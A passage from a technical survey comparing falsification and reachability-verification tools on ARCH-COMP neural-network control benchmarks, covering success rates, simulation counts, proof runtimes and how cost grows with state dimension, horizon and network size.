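| Uniform random | 10, 38.6 | 10, 277.2 | no result | no result |
| ARIsTEO | 4, 49.8 | 10, 96.0 | 0 | 2, 62.5 |
| ATheNA | 10, 321.9 | 10, 58.0 | 0 | 3, 991.3 |
| ForeSee | 10, 115.1 | 10, 115.1 | 8, 237.5 | 8, 237.5 |
| FReaK | 10, 2.0 | 10, 37.2 | 10, 30.9 | 10, 534.0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | 10, 366.9 | 10, 75.9 | 0 | 0 |
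| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | 10, 15.2 | 10, 145.8 | no result | no result |

FReaK has the strongest results overall. It needed two simulations on average with free signals, and it was the only tool to succeed in every trial with the wider tolerance. FReaK did not take part in 2026, when GLLMPro succeeded in all ten trials with the wider tolerance and three segments, after 170 simulations on average.

ForeSee's figures are the same in both settings, so they probably come from a single set of runs. Its 2026 results are separate for each setting. With the wider tolerance, it succeeded in nine trials with free signals but only five with three segments.

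The number of successes in ten trials can vary a lot by chance. On the wider tolerance with three segments, ARIsTEO went from two successes in 2025 to four in 2026, while ATheNA went from three to one. Khandait and colleagues describe the same configuration for both tools in both years. A difference of two successes between tools in one year is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### How the input format changes the difficulty

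Part-X needed almost ten times as many simulations with three constant segments as with free signals, and random search needed seven times as many. The random search results suggest that violating signals make up about 2.6% of its search space with free signals and 0.4% with three segments. This is probably because the magnet can settle too late after any change of target, and a free signal can change the target up to 13 times in a run, while three segments allow only two changes.

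ATheNA and ConBO-LS, by contrast, needed about a fifth as many simulations with three segments. They search over more numbers when the signal has more control points, and this may have slowed them more than the extra violations helped. The choice of signal probably matters too. Part-X found most of its violations with free signals within about 20 simulations, whereas ConBO-LS took more than 200 in half of its trials, although it began with 100 samples. This difference is hard to explain if both searched the same signals.

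Random search also beat ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS in the free setting. When every team had to use the same three-segment format, all the guided searches in the table needed fewer simulations than random search. The fixed format is the better basis for comparing search algorithms, because results in the free setting also depend on how well each team chose its signals.

The magnet's other requirement, that it rise above 3.2 and then settle near 2, shows an even larger effect. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS failed in every trial with free signals but succeeded in every trial with three segments. This requirement covers only the first 3 of 40 time units. If the segments are equally long, the second and third begin after the requirement has ended, so the outcome depends only on the first target. Random search succeeded in eight of ten trials, which suggests that the violating targets make up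 roughly a thousandth of the range from 1.95 to 2.05. An engineer who noticed that only the first target matters could test a fine grid of values for it.

### An optimal-control falsifier on the magnet

Kötz and colleagues also learn a surrogate of the magnet, but theirs is nonlinear. They train a neural network to predict how quickly the magnet's state changes, then use symbolic regression to replace the network with a short formula. The formula lets an optimiser compute exact derivatives and adjust the whole input signal at once to reduce robustness. They test the resulting signal on the real model and retrain the network if the signal doesn't violate the requirement.

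The optimiser needs a smooth function, but robustness contains minima and maxima. The method replaces the minimum of several margins a₁, a₂, ... with

−(1/k) log(e^(−ka₁) + e^(−ka₂) + ...)

The formula approaches the true minimum as k grows. Kötz and colleagues use k = 2, which gives −0.17 for margins of 0.05 and 0.35, although the true minimum is 0.05 and the run is safe. The smoothing can therefore produce a spurious violation even with a perfect surrogate, so the test on the real model is essential.

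They allowed only ten runs of the real model per trial and made ten trials for each requirement:

| Requirement | Successful trials | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| Settle near the target | 10 | 3.0 |
| Settle, wider tolerance | 10 | 2.4 |
| Rise above 3.2, then settle near 2 | 6 | 4.8 |

These counts leave out lucky violations, where the optimiser failed to converge but its signal still broke the requirement. The figures for the other tools come from the 2024 competition report, and Kötz and colleagues did not rerun those tools.

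The input signals differ too. Kötz and colleagues let the optimiser choose the signal freely within its upper and lower limits, in steps of 0.2 s for the two settling requirements. They report that the counterexamples change the target so rapidly that the magnet never has time to settle. The competition's rules seem to exclude many of these signals, since even the free setting requires at least 3 time units between jumps. This makes the first two results hard to compare with those of other tools.

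Being able to change the target quickly probably helps less with the third requirement, because the target has to stay between 1.95 and 2.05. In the 2025 competition, FReaK found a violation in all ten trials in both settings, but it needed an average of 192 simulations in one and 165 in the other. The new method is therefore promising when each simulation takes a lot of computation, though it found no violation in four of ten trials within its small simulation budget.

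### Results on the steam condenser

In 2025, FReaK found violations of the condenser's pressure requirement in all ten trials with free signals, after 45 simulations on average, and the organisers' check confirmed all ten. Six other tools (ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, ForeSee, ConBO-LS and Part-X) found no violation in any of their trials.

Khandait and colleagues don't analyse the reason, but a linear surrogate may be quite accurate over the condenser's narrow input range. A violation may also require a particular combination of values across many control points, which FReaK's solver can compute directly but a random signal would rarely match.

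Without FReaK, the 2026 results contain no violation of this requirement. A reader of only that year's tables could easily conclude that the condenser's controller is safe. With 20 constant segments, no tool found a violation in either year, and FReaK has no result for that format, so it's unclear whether any signal of that form violates the requirement.

Song and colleagues also found no violation when they tested three other learned condenser controllers. FReaK succeeded on a different controller and requirement, but its success makes it more plausible that their search was also too weak to find a violation. Running FReaK on those three controllers would be a natural next test.

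## Comparing runtimes

The two ARCH-COMP categories measure computational effort in different units. For AINNCS, Sasaki and colleagues give times in seconds, all measured on one server with a 64-core processor. The falsification category counts simulations. In the 2025 report, Khandait and colleagues give the mean and median number of simulations over successful trials only. Participants ran those trials on their own machines with different versions of MATLAB. The 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues follows the same rules. Participants may also submit running times, but neither report includes them.

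A count of simulations doesn't depend on the computer, so it is easier to reuse than a time in seconds. The Ψ-TaLiRo team submitted nothing new in 2026, so the organisers reprinted its 2025 counts, which are still valid because the benchmarks hadn't changed. But a count leaves out all the work a tool does between simulations, which a time in seconds includes. Sasaki and colleagues warn, though, that times partly reflect the programming language, even on a shared server.

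### Converting simulations into seconds

A falsifier's running time for one trial is

T = n × s + c

where n is the number of simulations, s is the time per simulation and c is the time the falsifier spends on its own computation, such as fitting a model and choosing the next input. The falsification reports give n but not s, which varies enormously. ARIsTEO's developers designed it for models that take hours to simulate once. At one hour each, the full budget of 1,500 simulations would take about two months. One run of the single pendulum, with two equations and a horizon of one second, should take milliseconds.

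The only published evidence on c concerns Part-X, one of Ψ-TaLiRo's two searches. Khandait and colleagues list the share of Part-X's total time spent on simulation, which ranges from 39% on the F-16 to 96% on one requirement for the line of cars. They want to reintroduce this ratio for all tools once they have defined it formally.

The levitating magnet with three constant segments can serve as an example. Part-X needed 145.8 simulations on average, and simulation took 87.3% of its time. Suppose that one simulation takes 0.5 s. Then

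- simulation takes 145.8 × 0.5 = 72.9 s,
- the whole trial takes 72.9 / 0.873 = 83.5 s,
- Part-X's own computation takes the remaining 10.6 s.

(Part-X also estimates how much of the search space violates the requirement, so the published share may include work done after the first violation.)

Uniform random search needed 277.2 simulations on the same problem, or 138.6 s at the same speed, with almost no computation between simulations. Part-X is faster here only because simulation is slow. If someone rewrote the magnet model in faster code and a simulation took 0.01 s, random search would finish in 2.8 s, while Part-X would still need its 10.6 s plus 1.5 s of simulation. The two searches take equally long at about 0.08 s per simulation. When someone moves an AINNCS problem to a falsifier, a search that saves simulations may take longer than random search, because AINNCS plants are small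 sets of equations and probably run faster than a Simulink model.

Other falsifiers do even more work between simulations. FReaK needed only 37.2 simulations on this problem, but it must also fit and search its surrogate. At 0.5 s per simulation, FReaK would be faster than Part-X only if fitting and searching took less than about 1.7 s per simulation. GLLMPro gets up to eight candidates per request from a language model, so its average of 158 simulations involves at least 20 requests. Its budget excludes those requests and the candidates it rejects before simulation.

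### Averages that leave out failures

To count the failed trials as well, suppose that a tool succeeds in a fraction p of its trials, after m simulations on average, and that each failed trial uses the full budget B. Someone who repeats the trial until it succeeds will see (1 − p)/p failures on average first, so the expected cost of one violation is

m + B × (1 − p)/p

The table applies this to the 2026 results for the magnet with the wider tolerance and three segments, with B = 1,500.

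| Tool | Successes out of 10 | Average over successes | Expected simulations per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLLMPro | 10 | 170 | 170 |
| ATheNA | 1 | 305 | 13,805 |
| ARIsTEO | 4 | 358 | 2,608 |
| ForeSee | 5 | 809 | 2,309 |

ATheNA has the second-lowest average but by far the highest expected cost. ForeSee has the highest average, yet only GLLMPro has a lower expected cost. These estimates are rough, since using ATheNA's 2025 results lowers its expected cost from 13,805 to about 4,500.

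The usual average, which counts only successful trials, can get worse when a tool improves. ARIsTEO's average rose from 62.5 simulations in 2025 to 357.8 in 2026, but it succeeded in four trials instead of two, and its expected number of simulations per violation fell from about 6,060 to 2,610.

The AINNCS tables can hide failures too. JuliaReach's table has no row for the standard navigation controller, which JuliaReach could not verify. For the docking spacecraft, the table lists "unknown" with a time of 7.5 s, but the text gives the same time, rounded to 7 s, for a successful proof with half the range of initial velocities. A reader could easily mistake the 7.5 s for the time JuliaReach spent on the full problem.

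### Violations and proofs on one server

No dedicated falsifier has a published time on the AINNCS server. The fairest available evidence comes from the reachability tools themselves, because CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found violations in some AINNCS problems and proofs in others on the same machine. Their times in seconds for the double pendulum and the airplane were:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
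|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | verified, 825 |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 |

On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach took 57 times as long to produce a proof as to show a violation, and JuliaReach took about 2,100 times as long. JuliaReach's ratio is high because it divided the initial set into 72 boxes for the proof, and each box took about 11.5 s, or 29 times as long as the single run that showed the violation. Much of that factor of 29 probably comes from the settings, since the proof needed a tolerance of 0.000000001 and the violation needed only 0.01.

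These ratios do not compare the time needed to prove and to refute the same property, because the two instances differ in both network and specification. They share the same plant and initial set, with both angles and both velocities between 1 and 1.3. The "less robust" controller updates every 0.05 s and has to keep all four variables between −1.7 and 2 for 1 s. The "more robust" controller updates every 0.02 s and has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 s. The tighter limits leave much less time to react, since an angle that starts at 1.3 and keeps growing at 1.3 radians per second passes 1.5 after 0.15 s but takes 0.54 s to pass 2.

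A cleaner experiment would keep one network and change only the limits. For example, someone could take the "more robust" controller, whose violation is known, and widen its limits until a tool can prove that it stays inside them. The time to find the violation and the time to complete the proof would then be for the same closed loop.

The proof times are also a poor guide to which tool has the faster method. CROWN-Reach averaged 0.3 s for each of its 225 boxes, less than the 1.2 s it took to find one violation. This suggests that it analysed many boxes at once, which its developers describe as a feature of the tool. JuliaReach's developers say that they analysed the boxes for TORA one after another, and they probably did the same here. With 64 cores, JuliaReach could in principle analyse its 72 boxes in two rounds, or about 23 s.

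CORA took 5.6 s on both instances, but on the "less robust" controller it stopped without an answer, so that runtime can't be compared with the 67 s and 825 s the other tools needed for a proof.

### The airplane and VerticalCAS

All three tools falsified the airplane's specification in under seven seconds. The benchmark's equations show that the violation is easy to find. In the corner of the initial set where JuliaReach starts, the three orientation angles are at their upper limit and the airplane is moving sideways at about 1.27 units per second. At that speed it would pass the sideways limit of 1 after 0.79 s, so the controller would have to slow it down almost immediately. JuliaReach can stop after seven of the 20 control periods, while a proof would have to cover all 20. Because the specification is false, there is no proof runtime to compare with.

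VerticalCAS allows a closer comparison between verdicts. Its cases use the same networks, requirement and range of initial altitudes, and differ only in the initial climb rate and the rule that replaces the pilot. The table gives the range of times in seconds. JuliaReach ran only the cases in which the rule always picks the middle acceleration.

| Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
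| Verified | 0.118 to 0.215 | 0.269 to 0.386 | 0.001 to 0.022 |
| Falsified | 0.032 to 0.065 | 0.030 to 0.204 | 0.0003 |

On average, CORA took about three times as long for a proof as for a violation, and CROWN-Reach took four to five times as long. The gap is much smaller than on the double pendulum, probably because VerticalCAS advances in ten discrete steps with a simple formula, so a tool has no differential equations to enclose. The climb rate is also a single number in each case, and only the altitude varies, over a range of 4 feet.

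CROWN-Reach took longest to find a violation, 0.204 s, for a climb rate of −22.5 under the rule that brings the aircraft closer together. The same climb rate is safe with the middle acceleration, so perhaps only a few starting altitudes lead to a violation and random simulation took longer to find one. But CORA's time for this case was not unusual, so the software could also be the cause.

JuliaReach's runtimes are too short to give a meaningful ratio. One of its two proofs took 22 times as long as the other, although the problems are nearly the same. A one-off start-up delay could explain the difference.

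The proofs are quick partly because the pilot follows a fixed rule. A tool could cover every pilot by analysing each possible sequence of choices separately. There are at most 59,049 sequences, which would take up to two and a half hours on one core at CORA's average of about 0.15 s per proof. The actual time would be shorter because some advisories leave the pilot no choice, but it would still be far more than a fraction of a second.

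### What the times leave out

Neither category's results include the time that people spend on tuning, which Khandait and colleagues say can be very time-consuming for some falsifiers.

For a proof, much of this effort goes into choosing the split. JuliaReach got its 72 boxes by dividing the double pendulum's two angles into two parts each, one velocity into three and the other into six. CROWN-Reach divided each angle into five parts and each velocity into three. Because JuliaReach divided the velocities more finely than the angles and CROWN-Reach did the opposite, a newcomer would have trouble guessing a good split in advance.

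Suppose an engineer running JuliaReach tries 16 boxes, then 36, and succeeds with 72. If every box takes 11.5 s, the two failed attempts add about 10 minutes to the published proof time of 14 minutes. Stopping each attempt as soon as one box fails would reduce the added time.

Simulation counts for falsifiers have the same problem. FlexiFal learns from an initial set of simulations, and its developers chose the size of that set by trial and error, looking for small values that still led to a violation. The published counts therefore exclude the simulations used to find the settings that worked.

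JuliaReach's times for the double pendulum and the airplane also exclude the time taken to choose a starting point, because its developers started it at the corner where the violation lies. CROWN-Reach used the same corner for the double pendulum. Random sampling from the whole box would almost never hit that corner exactly, so either CROWN-Reach's sampler checks corners or someone chose the point. CORA's times probably include its random search.

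The missing search need not take long. The double pendulum's initial set has 16 corners, so checking all of them with JuliaReach at 0.4 s each would take about 6 s. The airplane's has 64, so checking them at 1.9 s each would take about two minutes. The airplane check would actually take somewhat longer, because a safe run has to continue to the end of the horizon. Ordinary simulations are faster, so an engineer could simulate every corner first and use JuliaReach only to confirm a violation.

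The search becomes slow when the bad starts are few and away from the corners. If they fill one thousandth of the box, random search needs 1,000 runs on average. That would take about half an hour with validated runs at 1.9 s each, or 10 s with ordinary simulations at 0.01 s each. JuliaReach's published times do not measure this kind of search.

The AINNCS tables give one time per problem, without repeated runs or a measure of spread. A difference of a second or two between tools may come from start-up time or, for CORA, from the starting points of its random runs.

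### Changes between years

The 2025 and 2026 editions of AINNCS used the same benchmarks and the same type of server, so Sasaki and colleagues can compare the times directly. JuliaReach changed the most:

| Benchmark | 2025 | 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 232 s | 66 s | 3.5 times |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 40 min | 14 min | 2.9 times |
| Single pendulum | 11 s | 4 s | 2.7 times |
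| Unicycle | 16 s | 7 s | 2.3 times |

JuliaReach's speed-ups followed a rewrite of the Taylor model libraries it uses. One reason for the rewrite was that recent versions of the Julia compiler had made the old code much slower, so some of the improvement may only recover lost speed. Times for CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax stayed about the same.

The verdicts hardly changed for any of the four tools. Faster code speeds up proofs that a tool could already complete, but it tightens an enclosure only if someone uses the saved time for smaller boxes or more precise settings.

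Runtimes can also change quickly between editions. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year, including for JuliaReach on TORA's ReLU controller, and better verification results. For 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report only slight improvements, for CORA and NNV on selected benchmarks.

A ratio between proof time and violation time can therefore go out of date even if the problem stays the same. The double pendulum ratio would be about 6,000 instead of 2,100 if it used JuliaReach's 2025 time for the proof and its 2026 time for the violation. Anyone who quotes such a ratio should give the year and the tool version.

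### Comparing a search with a proof

A direct comparison would give a falsifier the same server and the same time as a reachability tool. Suppose one simulation of the double pendulum takes 0.01 s, including the falsifier's own computation. The falsifier could then run 6,700 simulations in the 67 s that CROWN-Reach needed for its proof, and 82,500 in JuliaReach's 825 s. If a different controller violated its specification from 1 in 6,700 of the initial states in the box, random search would take about 67 s on average to find a violation. Rarer violations would take longer to find, unless using robustness to guide the search led the falsifier to them.

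The falsifier's time also depends on the user's budget, because a run that finds nothing lasts until the budget runs out. GoTube v2.0, a statistical reachability tool that took part in 2024, computes an enclosure that holds with a confidence level set by the user, and a lower level gives a faster result. Its developers suggest starting with low confidence and raising it only if the tool returns "verified", because higher confidence can't turn "falsified" or "unknown" into a proof. Running times are therefore hard to interpret without the confidence level for GoTube and the budget and success rate for a falsifier.

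The published AINNCS times all come from reachability tools, so they support a narrower comparison, between finding an easy violation and proving that none exists. When a violation was easy to find, the three tools showed it in less than seven seconds. Proving that no violation existed took a fraction of a second on VerticalCAS and between one and 14 minutes on the double pendulum. These times don't show whether a dedicated falsifier is faster than a reachability tool.

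## How cost grows with state dimension and horizon

Larger problems generally take longer to verify, but a closed loop can be large in four ways that are easy to confuse. It can have a high state dimension (the number of variables that describe the plant), many uncertain starting coordinates, many control steps, or many neurons in its network. The number of uncertain starting coordinates can be smaller than the state dimension because some variables start at a known value. The quadrotor, for example, has 12 state variables but only six uncertain coordinates.

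The table compares these quantities with the time Sasaki and colleagues report for each of CORA's 2026 proofs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) confirms the sizes given here for the pendulum and TORA networks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Uncertain at the start | Control steps | Hidden neurons | CORA's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 4.1 s |
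| Navigation, trained on sets | 4 | 2 | 30 | 128 | 2.3 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 | 30 | 128 | 412 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 4 | 4 | 20 | 300 | 9.0 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 4 | 50 | 500 | 8.0 s |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 500 | not stated | 227 s, smaller initial set |
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 | 50 | 100 | 3.2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 6 | 30 | 192 | 5.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 50 | 192 | 33 s |

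None of the four quantities predicts the times on its own. The slowest proof is for the standard navigation controller, which has only two uncertain coordinates and a fairly small network.

### Splitting and the number of boxes

If a tool divides the range of each of d uncertain coordinates into k equal parts, it produces k^d boxes. With eight parts per coordinate, two coordinates give 64 boxes, four give 4,096 and six give 262,144.

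Each extra box also improves precision less when there are more coordinates. If the error is proportional to the square of a box's width, as it is in the Taylor model of sin θ, cutting the error to a hundredth requires splitting each coordinate's range into ten parts, which produces 100 boxes for two coordinates and a million for six.

The required k depends on the tool. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, NNV needed 35 × 40 = 1,400 boxes to prove the single pendulum's specification in 2025, while JuliaReach needed 12. At NNV's resolution, six uncertain coordinates would require 1,400³, or about 2.7 billion, boxes.

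The time per box varies too. For the two TORA controllers that have to reach a region, NNV used 768 boxes for one and 384 for the other, yet the smaller number took 118 s and the larger only 64 s. The plant and the number of neurons are the same, so the difference probably comes from the activation functions. A rough formula for the cost of a proof is therefore

number of boxes × control steps × time per step

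The uncertain coordinates affect the number of boxes, while the state dimension and the network mainly affect the time per step.

### The quadrotor

Three tools tried the quadrotor in 2026, with very different results:

| Tool | Boxes | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | no splitting reported | verified | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | verified | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | no splitting reported | verified only for a much smaller initial set | about 10 s |

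CROWN-Reach took about 100 times as long as CORA on the same server. The gap was similar in 2025, when CROWN-Reach's proof took 3,485 s and CORA's took 30 s.

CROWN-Reach kept the number of boxes down by splitting unevenly. It divided each of the three position coordinates into eight parts and one of the three velocities into two, and did not split the other two. Dividing all six dimensions into eight parts would have given 262,144 boxes, which would have taken about ten days at the same average time per box.

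Splitting the horizontal position multiplies the number of boxes by 64, although this variable doesn't appear on the right-hand side of any of the plant's equations. The specification constrains only the altitude, which the horizontal position can affect only through the network. Much of the splitting therefore seems meant to tighten the enclosure of the network, or of its interaction with the plant.

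CROWN-Reach also took longer per box on the quadrotor than on smaller plants, averaging 3.4 s compared with 0.2 s for the standard navigation controller. Each control step took about ten times as long. The quadrotor's 12 state variables may explain the difference, since a cubic polynomial has 35 coefficients in four variables and 455 in twelve.

JuliaReach proved the specification only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, while the benchmark allows −0.4 to 0.4. Each side of the smaller box is a hundredth of the original length, so in six dimensions the box has a trillionth of the volume. Covering the whole initial set with boxes of this size at 10 s each would take about 300,000 years on one core. Larger boxes might also work, but splitting the initial set is impractical when the enclosure is far too loose.

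CORA's 33 s run time shows that the k^d formula isn't a general rule for 12-state systems. The formula gives the amount of computation required when a tool splits every coordinate, but one with tight enough enclosures doesn't have to split any.

### Random search in more dimensions

Random search has an exponential problem of its own. Suppose the violating starts fill one corner of the initial box and extend a tenth of the way along each side. A random start lands there with probability 0.1^d:

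| Uncertain coordinates | Probability per run | Average runs needed | Chance of success in 1,500 runs | Corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 | almost 100% | 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 14% | 16 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 64 |

Simulating every corner finds this violation in at most 16 runs in four dimensions and 64 in six. But if a violating region of the same size lies in the middle of the box, simulating the corners misses it. A regular grid needs about ten points per side to guarantee hitting such a region wherever it lies, which takes about as many runs as random search does on average.

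A falsifier that uses robustness can need only d + 2 runs instead of 10^d. In six dimensions, it could simulate the centre of the box and then six more starts, each with a different coordinate raised. Comparing the seven robustness values shows which way to move each coordinate to lower robustness, so the eighth run can start from the corner in that direction. This works only if robustness falls fairly steadily towards the violation.

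The dimension also matters less if the violation depends on only a few coordinates. If it depends on two of six, and the violating values fill a tenth of each of those two ranges, random search finds a violation about once in 100 runs.

If one quadrotor simulation took 0.01 s, a falsifier could run about 3,300 in the 33 s that CORA took for its proof. If a different quadrotor controller failed in one corner region of the size above, random search would have a 0.3% chance of finding the failure in that time, while checking all 64 corners would take less than a second.

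### Input signals add dimensions

When a falsifier searches over an input signal, the number of dimensions is the total number of control points across all inputs, plus the number of uncertain starting coordinates. This gives 20 dimensions for the steam condenser and 40 for the line of cars.

Checking every corner, meaning every signal that uses only the highest and lowest values, is no longer practical here. The condenser has 2^20 (about a million) such signals, and the line of cars has about a trillion.

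When the input is a signal, a longer horizon also enlarges the search space. The condenser's 20 segments cover 35 s. Extending the check to 70 s with segments of the same length would double the length of each simulation and the number of dimensions, raising the number of corner signals from about a million to about a trillion. For most AINNCS problems, a longer horizon only makes each simulation longer, because the search has no inputs to vary after the start.

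The unicycle is an exception because its speed is subject to a small disturbance. If the disturbance can change at every control step, a falsifier must choose 50 disturbance values as well as the four starting coordinates, so a search over the starting box alone covers four of the 54 dimensions.

### Error over many control steps

Simulation time grows roughly in proportion to the horizon. A run with 500 control steps evaluates the network 500 times, so it takes about ten times as long as a run with 50 if each step takes the same time. Apart from numerical error, the simulated state is as precise at the end of the run as at the beginning.

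An enclosure can get worse at every step, because the tool passes the error from one control period on to the next. A simple model of its width w is

w(k+1) = a × w(k) + e

where a is the factor by which one step stretches or shrinks the enclosure, and e is the new error from enclosing the network and the plant. The table starts with a width of 0.2 and adds an error of 0.0001 per step.

| a | Width after 50 steps | Width after 500 steps |
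|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.076 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| 1.02 | 0.55 | about 4,100 |

A good controller pulls neighbouring runs together, so the growth factor per step, a, is often below 1 for the real reachable set. If the tool captures only part of how the control depends on the state, a can rise above 1 for its enclosure even though the controller works. The enclosure might still be tight enough for a proof after 50 steps, but it would be too loose after 500.

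The horizon then affects the number of boxes too. With a = 1.01, going from 50 to 100 steps makes the final enclosure about 1.6 times as wide. Keeping the original width requires splitting each coordinate into 1.6 times as many parts, which gives about seven times as many boxes for four uncertain coordinates and 20 times as many for six. Each box also needs twice as many steps. A falsifier that searches only over starting states would need twice as much time per run.

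Validated simulation has the same weakness in a milder form. It starts from a single point, so w(0) is zero, but the new error e still accumulates, which makes late violations harder to confirm than early ones.

### CartPole

CartPole's 500 control steps cover 10 s. The cart's position and the pole's angle can each start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. From 8 s on, the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity must all stay between −0.001 and 0.001.

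The enclosure must therefore become 100 times narrower within 400 steps, or about 1.1% narrower per step on average. A tool whose errors widen the enclosure by 1.1% per step would make no progress. An enclosure that shrinks steadily can still end up too wide. In the table above, the enclosure with a = 0.98 levels off at a width of 0.005 because each step adds as much error as the controller removes, but CartPole allows only 0.002.

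In Sasaki and colleagues' results, CORA's proof covers only a box with sides cut to 40% of their original length. Starting from this box, the enclosure has to narrow only by a factor of 40, or 0.9% per step. The smaller box also reduces the errors that depend on its width. The result was the same in 2025, but took 241 s instead of 227 s.

CORA took about 0.45 s per control step on CartPole and 0.67 s on the quadrotor, so CartPole's individual steps are not unusually slow. CartPole's long horizon lengthens the analysis, but the precision it requires is the bigger problem.

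Dividing each side into three would give 81 boxes, all smaller than the one that CORA verified. At 227 s each, they would take about five hours on one core. However, CORA's box lies in the centre, and boxes near the edges start further from upright, where the plant may be harder to enclose. Nobody in the competition has reported a proof for the full set. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 s on a benchmark called "Balancing", which is presumably CartPole.

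A falsifier can search the full box without any of these difficulties. It varies only four coordinates, and a longer horizon lengthens each run without adding dimensions to the search.

### From a few dimensions to twelve

Some early reachability tools approximated the whole network as a single function from state to control. They sampled the network's inputs to bound the approximation error, and Wang and colleagues write that this limited the tools to systems with only a few dimensions. With ten values sampled per input, a network with two inputs needs 100 samples and one with 12 inputs needs a trillion.

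Later tools work through the network layer by layer. An activation function takes a single number as input, so a tool can approximate each neuron separately. The work in this part of the analysis then grows with the number of neurons and no longer grows exponentially with the number of network inputs.

POLAR-Express, a tool Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, combines this approach with Taylor models that express the control in terms of the starting state. It can use higher-order polynomials for the activation functions, which can reduce the error. For a ReLU neuron with an input between −1 and 1, a band that follows a suitable quadratic curve is 0.25 high, half the height of the straight band.

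A tighter approximation of one neuron doesn't always give a tighter final result. Wang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of a sigmoid neuron. One has a little over half the error of the other, but when each is combined with an uncertain input, the more accurate one produces an error interval almost twice as wide. POLAR-Express therefore combines both candidates with the incoming set before choosing between them. The example concerns a single neuron, but it illustrates why the accuracy of one step is a poor guide to the error after many.

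POLAR-Express took 1.8 s on one small benchmark, compared with 7.1 s for its predecessor POLAR, and produced tighter sets. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, tested it against six other tools on plants with up to 12 state variables and report that it was the fastest and most precise. POLAR-Express is not among the tools in the 2025 or 2026 competition.

They also expected the tools they classed as enclosing only ranges, such as CORA, to accumulate large errors when the plant is nonlinear or the initial set is large. The quadrotor has both features, yet CORA now proves its specification 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which does track how the control depends on the state. The classification may still help explain the methods, but it doesn't predict which tool will handle a large problem.

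### Training and network size

The two navigation controllers differ only in their trained weights, so they show how much training affects the time a proof takes.

| Tool | Standard training | Trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| NNV (2025) | no proof | 405 s |

CORA took about 180 times as long for the standard controller as for the one trained on sets, and CROWN-Reach took six times as long. The 2025 times for these two tools are similar. Training on sets presumably makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the state, which gives a tighter enclosure.

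CROWN-Reach used 26 times as many boxes for the standard controller, but its time rose only sixfold. It analyses boxes in parallel, and 25 boxes probably leave much of a 64-core server idle. Time can therefore grow more slowly than the number of boxes until the hardware is fully used.

A falsifier would spend the same time per simulation on both controllers, because the two networks have the same layers. A larger network takes longer to simulate, but the added time is small in absolute terms. The pendulum's network takes about 700 multiplications per output and the docking spacecraft's takes about 67,000, and a modern processor should finish even the larger number in well under a millisecond.

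### CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues published CLIPPER in September 2026 to make proofs scale better with the size of the network and the plant. It uses branch-and-bound, which first computes a bound for the whole problem. If that bound is too loose to give an answer, the method splits the problem into parts and repeats. The best verifiers for networks alone already work this way and compute the bounds for many parts at once on a graphics processor. CLIPPER extends the method to the closed loop.

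To do this, it needs linear bounds on the plant as well as the network. It evaluates each nonlinear term of the plant on a grid and finds one lower and one upper plane that enclose the term over the whole box. Take x² between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2. Valid upper values at these points are 0, 1 and 4, and valid lower values are 0.25 less. If CLIPPER picks a slope of 2, shifting the line past all the values on each side gives

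2x − 1.25 ≤ x² ≤ 2x

The gap is 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at 1, it can use a different slope in each half. On the left half, a slope of 1 gives x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x, with a gap of 0.25. Every slope gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search for a good slope without invalidating the proof.

CLIPPER then builds one large graph with a copy of the network and the plant for each control step. By default, it draws a new box around the states after every step, which is fast but discards how those states depend on the starting state. If the sets are too wide for a proof, it bounds the later states directly as linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances.

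Most tools split only the initial set. CLIPPER can also split the states at a later control step, where the enclosure may have become too wide. It chooses the split that it estimates will improve the bound most. It can also split on individual neurons, for example by treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU neuron separately.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on nine of the 12 AINNCS benchmarks, leaving out CartPole, VerticalCAS and the double pendulum. They converted the plants to discrete time with Euler steps. The table gives the times in seconds. "No" means the tool reached no usable result, and a dash means it doesn't support the problem.

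| Problem | Hidden layers | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | no | 12.0 | 111 |
| TORA, ReLU | 3 × 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | no | 562 | 984 |
| TORA, sigmoid* | 3 × 20 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – | – |
| TORA, ReLU and tanh* | 3 × 20 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Unicycle | 1 × 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no | no | 3,941 | 16,348 |
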